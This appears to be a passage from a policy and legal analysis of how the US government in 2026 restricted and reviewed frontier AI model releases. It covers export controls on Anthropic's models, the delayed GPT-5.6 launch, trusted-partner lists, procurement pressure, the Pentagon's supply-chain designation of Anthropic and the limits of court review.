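A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own figures only partly support that description. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as the April version of Mythos with roughly a third of the output. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs without building a complete working attack by itself. Officials had published no threshold for deciding which result counted.

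Altman called the launch "Bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that the company was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had the green light, which the White House then disputed. OpenAI announced that night that the public launch would follow on Thursday. Lutnick's letters recorded what Anthropic could and could not do, but OpenAI's permission, if it was permission, seems to have consisted of meetings and test results.

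### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials, rather than developers, were now choosing which organisations got early access to new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the government already had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Quartz (2026) interpreted the same report more cautiously, writing that the administration was moving to take control through a new programme, Gold Eagle, which would create a central body to decide which partners could join a rollout. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

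CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the two summaries differ on whether the system already existed or was planned. Earlier episodes make the report more plausible. Officials had approved the list of 111 organisations in the spring, Lutnick's June annex was a government list of permitted users, and OpenAI had told officials who its preview partners were. Foreign organisations had the most to lose. The administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models after it lifted the June controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

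The White House's denials were narrower than they sounded. It said of GPT-5.6 that companies alone decide the "timing and scope" of releases, which could be true even if a company formally chose exactly the partners that officials had picked. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens because, as Fortune (2026) reported, officials kept the list of trusted partners from the public when they settled the August framework.

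### Releases since August

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The next day Lutnick said in an interview that the administration now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). On 3 September OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better than Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). In November Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.2* to subscribers and developers.

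It is unclear which of these models, or of Google's Gemini 4 series, went through the government's review, or what officials asked for in any review. Some review seems likely, since GPT-6 Astra would fit the reported definition of a covered frontier model. Anthropic had also promised in June to give officials early access to any model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

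Without the text of the August framework or any notice of completed reviews, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a limited release reflects the company's caution or the government's. A phased rollout may follow a request from Washington, or the company may just be managing demand. Anthropic was already limiting Mythos to selected partners before any official objected to the list. In late September, OpenAI itself chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

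### Whether this is licensing

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued that it really created an involuntary licensing system. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what safeguards it would accept for a model as capable as Mythos.

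Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that officials set the standards for models, decide who gets them early and decide when the public gets them, and that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. The order against Anthropic, in Conner's view, is a standing threat to other developers. Conner's main concern is favouritism, because under secret rules an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner does not suggest that this has happened, and accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

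The administration responds, as it did about GPT-5.6, that developers need no permission and testing is voluntary. This largely describes the law after 30 June correctly. No known rule made OpenAI wait. But officials have sometimes described the system differently. The day after the order against Anthropic, one told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July what could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's pathway.

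The term "licensing" strictly applies only to the period from 12 to 30 June, when Anthropic needed a licence. The informal arrangement that followed lacks a licence's legal force, but Ball and Conner make a strong case that it is worse in two ways, because it has no published criteria and gives the developer no written decision to appeal. However, their evidence comes almost entirely from June and July. Releases have been frequent since then, and no known delay has been as clearly caused by the government as those were.

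The restrictions can also be defended by conceding that officials are in control and arguing that short delays are justified for the sake of security. The best argument for this view is the rationale for Glasswing, that if a model can find flaws in everyone's software, defenders should have it first. OpenAI objected that a staggered release also keeps the model from defenders who are not on the list. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks had warned that restricting access undercuts the president's own strategy for beating China, and that Trump's supporters in the industry were openly split on the question.

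In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that delaying a release does not slow development, because the developer keeps working on the next model. Users just get each model a fixed time later. Mowshowitz thought the first few weeks of delay mostly do little harm, since companies have other things to do in them. If American models were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a two-month wait would leave a lead of seven. By December, however, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so a two-month wait would use up most of the lead.

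Mowshowitz defended only the delay. He thought deciding each case privately and ad hoc was about the worst policy available. The estimate fits GPT-5.6, which arrived 13 days late, much better than Fable 5. People were already using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and some had built it into software that stopped working on a Friday night.

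## Why developers comply with requests

OpenAI complained about the limited release of GPT-5.6 but went along with it, although no law required it to. Officials can use several powers against developers that refuse their requests and can offer some favours to those that agree.

Export controls are the most abrupt of these powers. In June 2026 a single letter from the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market within hours. When officials ask a developer to hold a model back for two weeks, the developer now has to weigh the delay against the chance of losing all of the model's sales.

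Government contracts create pressure more slowly. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A large developer could survive losing a contract of that size. A security designation can hurt far more, because many of the developer's private customers also sell to the government and may drop a supplier that puts that business at risk. After the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the company estimated that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

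An investigation costs a company money and takes up managers' time before anyone has proved wrongdoing. In 1962, steel producers withdrew their price increases within days of hearing about a grand jury. In February 2026, President Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help agencies while they switched to other suppliers. His post did not name any law the company would break by refusing.

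The favours are smaller, but they add up. The largest developers had a say in the August framework while it was a draft. The June executive order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calls this the start of a federal distribution channel. A developer would not want to be left out of that channel while its rivals were in it.

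### From preference to requirement

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, thinks the order's disclaimer of licensing can be sincere because purchasing can have the same effect as a licence. The federal government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules, and decides who may sell. No ordinary customer has all of those roles. Tillipman describes three ways a government preference can become a requirement for suppliers.

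Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It never regulated private sales, but vendors had to document that their products met the standard, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. It was also cheaper to build one accessible product than to keep two versions. No statute does anything similar for the testing of frontier models.

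The second route is executive policy. The president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into guidance, and agencies write the guidance into their contracts. The order against "woke AI" followed this path. The Energy Department told its contracting officers to insert a clause on the administration's AI principles, made compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warned that a breach could end the contract.

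National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued within days of the June order, also gives developers a reason to comply. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. The government can already end most of its contracts for its own convenience, so the memorandum probably adds little legal power. But it instructs agencies to look at a company's conduct in general, and a developer cannot easily tell in advance how many refusals make a pattern.

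The third route is the terms of an individual purchase. An agency buying an AI system can give bidders credit for having put their models through the government's voluntary review, or count it when judging whether a bidder is a responsible supplier. Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which a bidder must meet to be considered, from a discriminator, which only improves its rating. A discriminator leaves the review formally voluntary, but if two of three bidders have gone through it, the third has a strong reason to do the same. Once nearly everyone complies, the agency can make the review a floor without much protest.

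Cloud security shows how guidance can become a requirement in practice before it becomes law. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. Few agencies could check a provider's security from scratch, so the program gave them a common baseline and saved each buyer from repeating the analysis. An official who bought an unauthorised service would have had to explain that choice after a breach. Providers soon needed authorisation in practice to sell cloud services to the government, and only later did Congress write the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. Anthropic also went through the process, and its Claude models received authorisation for the most sensitive unclassified work in June 2025.

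Frontier models are starting down a similar path. Most agencies cannot judge a model's hacking ability themselves, and none wants to be the one that chose the model behind a major incident. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the platform through which federal agencies test and adopt AI tools. Tillipman expects going through the government's review to become a credential, even though a "covered" designation is a warning about what a model can do. Unlike FedRAMP's public baseline, the threshold for a covered model is classified, so a supplier that lost a sale because of it would struggle to show that the assessment was wrong.

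Tillipman wrote this forecast in June, before the framework existed. Contractors also have some power to resist. When the Pentagon introduced a cybersecurity certification for its suppliers, industry lobbying narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years. But the companies were fighting over the terms, and they rarely stopped selling to the Pentagon.

### Suppliers who never deal with the government

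These requirements can reach a developer that has no government contract. Suppose a small software firm builds an application on a developer's model and licenses it to a consultancy that works for the Energy Department. The department's clause on AI principles applies to subcontractors at every tier, so the consultancy must impose it on the software firm, which will want assurances from the developer.

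This can happen even when no clause requires it. The consultancy certifies to the government that it has met its contract terms. If a component from down the chain makes that certification false, the consultancy may be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that submit false claims. So it will tend to demand commitments from its suppliers about where a model came from, how they report incidents, and whether they train on government data. The developer can refuse, but the software firm may then look for another model.

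Pressure on a particular developer spreads through the same chain. One of Anthropic's partners, whose contract with it was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Defense Department.

### The contract Anthropic would not accept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual, as the district court later found. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military did with the model. The Defense Department accepted these limits for two years and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance during that time.

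In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet be relied on in autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

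Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Although that designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

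Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered in a Truth Social post that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

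Agencies began to comply the same day. State Department staff received an internal message telling them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about staying with it. Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

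### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. Actions under the older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, can be challenged in an ordinary federal trial court. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Her main ground was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

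The government argued that it was reacting to a negotiating position, and the February ultimatum partly supports that argument because it was about contract terms. Lin was not persuaded, mostly because of the timing. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. That phrase entered the record only after the disagreement became public, and the government punished the company a day after Amodei's statement. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his post.

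Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the case against it and no chance to reply. A reply could have corrected the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped pressing the point in court.

The remaining grounds came from administrative law. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as applying to covert acts, not to an openly stated contract term. Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, which the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban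 on all commercial activity. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote on X, but Lin treated the post as a final agency action that a court could review. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority and the claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth had violated neither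 the act nor the Constitution.

Much of the D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the word "manipulate", which appears in the 2018 act's definition of supply chain risk where section 3252 has "subvert". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, so Anthropic's conduct could qualify without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that the majority's reading would make any contractor a supply chain risk if it was willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable.

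Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threat. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not obviously justify barring other contractors from using the supplier. Henderson's objection is also hard to answer, because terms of use are an ordinary part of selling software. If the ruling stands, officials will have more leverage in every negotiation over such terms.

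The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, so the different wording does not fully explain the split. Lin had more to consider, including the government-wide ban and the boycott. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal determination and thought judges owed the department more deference on national security.

Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided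 by early December. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August pending the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the August decision too.

The government-wide ban on Anthropic is blocked for now, but the company's exclusion from the Defense Department's supply chain under the 2018 act remains in force. Contractors have to plan for the stricter of the two rulings. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

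### Why a company would rather negotiate

Anthropic went to court over the designation in March. When the same administration imposed export controls in June, the company sent its senior staff to Washington and worked out terms instead.

Speed is only part of the reason developers comply. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after the suit was filed, and the talks over Fable 5 took about as long. But the injunction covered only one of the two statutes, and nine months later the company still does not know whether it will win on the other. The talks ended the controls completely, though with conditions.

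A court victory also gives a developer only limited protection. Lin could set aside the ban, but she could not make any agency buy Claude, and her injunction allowed the department to switch suppliers by lawful means. The injunction also did not stop another department from using a different power three months later. Whether or not the June order was retaliation, a developer that defeats officials on procurement still has to deal with them on exports, testing and the choice of trusted partners.

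Coercion can also be hard to prove. Hegseth and Trump had announced their reasons on social media, so Lin could quote them. A company has much less evidence to show a judge when an official makes a polite phone call and mentions no consequences. The June letter gave a security reason, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. Anthropic may also have thought that 18 days of lost sales, though painful, did not justify a second lawsuit, whereas the designation was permanent and threatened the whole company.

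Suing did not end Anthropic's cooperation, however. In April, with both cases under way, the company was briefing agencies on Mythos, and Amodei had what it called "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not believe the company was a saboteur. It also suggests that a developer can fight the government on one issue while negotiating on another, at least if officials want its product badly enough. Smaller developers may not have that advantage.

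### What other developers learned

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Days after Trump signed the June order, the company said it would comply and give the government early access to its covered models. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman connects this response to events in the spring, when every other developer watched a disagreement over contract terms grow into a government-wide ban.

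Others in the industry objected, but mostly not under their companies' names. The docket of the Washington case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations, which filed jointly, and from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. No rival developer filed its own. This may be ordinary caution, since companies often leave such filings to trade associations and have little commercial reason to help a rival. But rivals afraid of drawing attention would probably have done the same.

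Altman's tone also changed over the GPT-5.6 episode. He had called the limited release "Bad news", but once OpenAI could announce the full launch, he told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process", Axios reported. He may have meant both, but a company that expects to go through the same process with its next model has good reason to speak well of it, whatever its private opinion.

### Other reasons to agree

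Fear is one reason developers comply, but a developer that already wants to move carefully will often say yes because it agrees with the request. Some of what developers do is not well explained by fear. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public before any official asked it to, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgment. Both companies employ people who worry about what their models could do in the wrong hands, and officials who see classified intelligence may know things about attackers that the companies do not.

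Taking part also gives a company influence. The framework did not exist when the June order came out, so developers who took part could help write it. They had already had some success, since the government's access period shrank after the industry objected. Tillipman also points out that agreeing to a voluntary system is the best argument against a mandatory one. By July 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI safety law.

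Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, and a company may have all of them at once. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a developer clearly disagreed with what officials wanted. Shared concern about security does not explain well why OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, since the company objected to them partly on security grounds. OpenAI may have wanted a better process next time, or feared a letter from Commerce. Anthropic refused twice, in February and in June, and the government followed with a formal sanction each time.

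## Why requests and private agreements escape court review

Anthropic could sue the Defense Department because Hegseth had announced a decision and signed a formal determination. Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and need such a decision to challenge. OpenAI's customers had none in June. Officials who ask a developer for a favour may never make one.

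### Final agency action

The Supreme Court set the usual test for final agency action in Bennett v. Spear (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the Bureau of Reclamation that an irrigation project threatened two species of fish and that the bureau should keep more water in its reservoirs. Ranchers who stood to lose the water sued. The Court held that agency action is final if it meets two conditions. It must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative view does not count, and it must settle someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

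The ranchers won on this point because the document, though formally only advice, changed what the bureau could lawfully do. The Endangered Species Act protected the bureau from liability for harming some of the fish only if it followed the advice.

Most requests to companies have no legal effect. In Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2003), the commission's staff investigated a company's sprinkler heads, then sent it a letter saying they intended to find the product hazardous and asking for voluntary corrective action. The D.C. Circuit refused to review the letter. The company was under pressure, but it would have no obligation to act unless the commission brought a case and won.

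Private agreements are at least as hard to challenge. A developer that promises to let officials test its models has consented to the obligation, and its customers are not parties and may not even know the terms. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models but did not elaborate, according to Axios. The developer usually has the best claim against the government, and it gives up most of its reason to sue when it signs. HSF Kramer drew that lesson from Anthropic's experience and advised other businesses to consider whether negotiation might serve them better than litigation.

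### Who acted, and by what standard

An act of the President is not agency action. Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census and challenged how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), the Supreme Court held that the commerce secretary's report was not final, because the President still had to send the figures to Congress, and that the APA does not cover the President. When an agency only recommends something to the President, its recommendation may therefore escape review, and so may the President's decision to act on it.

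To decide whether a White House office is an agency, courts ask whether it does more than advise and assist the President. In Soucie v. David (1971), the D.C. Circuit treated the Office of Science and Technology as an agency because it also evaluated federal research programmes. That office was a forerunner of one of the two offices that made the GPT-5.6 request. A plaintiff could argue that its successor is also an agency, but would have to win that argument before a court would review the request.

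Courts also cannot review some agency decisions because Congress left them to the agency's discretion. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs states used for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. A court also cannot judge a choice for which it has no meaningful standard. The selection of trusted partners looks like such a choice. Just Security points out that Executive Order 14409 never defines the term, and the order describes only the general aims of early access, such as better security for critical infrastructure.

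Nor can a company sue to enforce the order itself, because of its disclaimer of enforceable rights.

Secrecy makes court review even harder. Judges normally decide an APA case on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it, and a request made by phone produces no such record. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the record did much to undermine the government's case. Nearly all the documents supporting the designation dated from after Hegseth had announced it, and Under Secretary Michael's two sworn statements, written a week apart, gave different accounts of the danger.

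Even the formal directive of 12 June was confidential at first, and three days later Rozenshtein still had to infer its legal basis. Bloomberg published the directive letter on 16 June, but members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June still relied on "publicly available accounts", according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

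### The exemption for export controls

The 12 June directive would easily pass the Bennett test. Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. But a customer could not use the APA to challenge the directive, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act.

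The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and judicial review provisions, with two exceptions, one of them for civil penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without a draft or a comment period. The company cannot ask a court whether the decision was reasonable, which Anthropic could do with the supply chain designation.

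The remaining claim is that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers. The main precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese spinning mill on its Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from most American exports, because it concluded that the mill used forced labour. The mill had a decent textual argument, since the provision that creates the list refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, while Congress mentioned human rights in a different part of ECRA.

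The mill still lost. The court held that a plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The court called such claims a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football, and gave the government further deference on national security and foreign policy. It also relied on a catch-all clause that lets the commerce secretary take any other action necessary to carry out ECRA unless a law prohibits it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who ruled against Anthropic this September, wrote the opinion.

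Since then the Supreme Court has ruled, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), that courts must decide what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that this matters for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. The ruling probably helps exporters less than other regulated companies, because Katsas described *ultra vires* review as more deferential than the doctrine Loper Bright abolished, and a plaintiff still has to find a clear prohibition.

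### Whether using a model is an export

The directive covered foreign nationals who only typed prompts into a website. Rozenshtein separates three things officials might control: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model online. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

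The export regulations might also cover some outputs. They apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous outputs.

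The remaining question is whether giving access to a model is an export. A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a prompt and a reply are not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access to technology does not count. It also concluded in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry rely on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown, and they were still on the BIS website in June.

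The government's best reply is probably that access to a model could in time reveal some of what its weights contain, through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation copies what a model can do without recovering how it was built.

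Congress has considered the gap too. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the bill was still with the Senate's banking committee in April. The bill would let the commerce secretary regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

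When U.S. House members discussed the *Remote Access Security Act*, they mostly talked about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill covered people from a few countries of concern, including China and Russia. But the bill's definition applies to any "foreign person", so a future secretary could use it against a Canadian. The bill would also leave open whether a model is a controlled item.

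Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. That is a sensible inference about what legislators believed, but it may carry little weight in court. In Changji Esquel, the mill also pointed to a pending bill that would have given the department the disputed power, and the court held that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command.

In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, says the rule targets China's access to advanced computing. Renting a chip differs from prompting a model, so the rule does not settle the question about Fable 5. But if the department relied on its existing powers, it no longer accepts that remote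 use is outside export law.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the regulations. They could still lose, because they rely mostly on BIS's own rules and opinions, and the D.C. Circuit doubted in *Changji Esquel* that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own regulations. The same problem affects the objection that Lutnick used a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict every foreigner.

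A challenger would have a stronger argument against Lutnick's other legal basis, a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies. Under that section, officials first identify the technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period. Commerce does not appear to have done this for Fable 5, and according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that no interagency review was required. This would at least give the challenger an argument based on the statute itself, though the government would reply that the military intelligence rule was enough on its own.

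### When the restriction has already ended

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If the defendant stops the conduct and a ruling would no longer make a difference, the case is moot and the court dismisses it. A claim for damages could survive, but the APA does not allow damages.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It had built its platform on Fable 5, which it had a contractual right to use, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also signalled it would seek an injunction. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which gave the government an obvious argument that the case was moot.

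Defendants could abuse this rule by stopping whenever a judge was close to ruling and starting again afterwards, so a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly to the government in FBI v. Fikre (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the FBI had put him on the No Fly List and offered to take him off if he became an informant. The government later removed him and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the government had not shown that he would stay off the list if he did similar things again, such as attending a particular mosque.

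Commerce's position in June was weaker than the FBI's because it had kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. The government could answer that Anthropic has since improved its safeguards and released newer models, so any future control would depend on different facts. But Lin rejected a mootness argument in August partly because officials still defended their actions and would not agree to an order against repeating them. Commerce has not disowned the June directive either.

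Another exception applies if the plaintiff shows that the conduct ends too soon to be fully litigated and that the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. In Kingdomware Technologies v. United States (2016), a dispute over government contracts, the Supreme Court considered even two years too short. The Fable 5 controls and the GPT-5.6 limits each lasted less than three weeks. Legion, which has Canadian staff, could plausibly expect to lose access again if Commerce restricted a later model. A security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could cite OpenAI's statement that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process as evidence that it might be left out again.

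These exceptions only keep a case alive. The plaintiff still needs a claim that the court can hear.

### The directive and the request compared

The table puts the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the request to OpenAI through the same conditions.

| Condition | Directive of 12 June | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| An agency acted | Passes. The commerce secretary signed it. | Uncertain. Two White House offices made the request, and a court might not treat them as agencies. |
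| The decision was complete | Passes. It took effect at once. | Probably fails. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step, and talks and testing continued. |
| It had legal consequences | Passes. Anthropic needed a licence and risked penalties. | Probably fails. OpenAI could have refused without breaking any known rule. |
| The APA allows review | Fails. ECRA exempts the decision. | Passes on its face. Officials did not invoke ECRA. |
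| A court has a standard to apply | Passes in part. Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation. | Fails. Officials had published no criteria. |
| The dispute is still live | Arguable. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls. | Arguable. Officials could ask again with the next model. |

The directive fails only one condition, which is enough to defeat an APA claim. If Commerce had acted under a statute without such an exemption, a court could have examined its reasons as closely as Lin examined Hegseth's.

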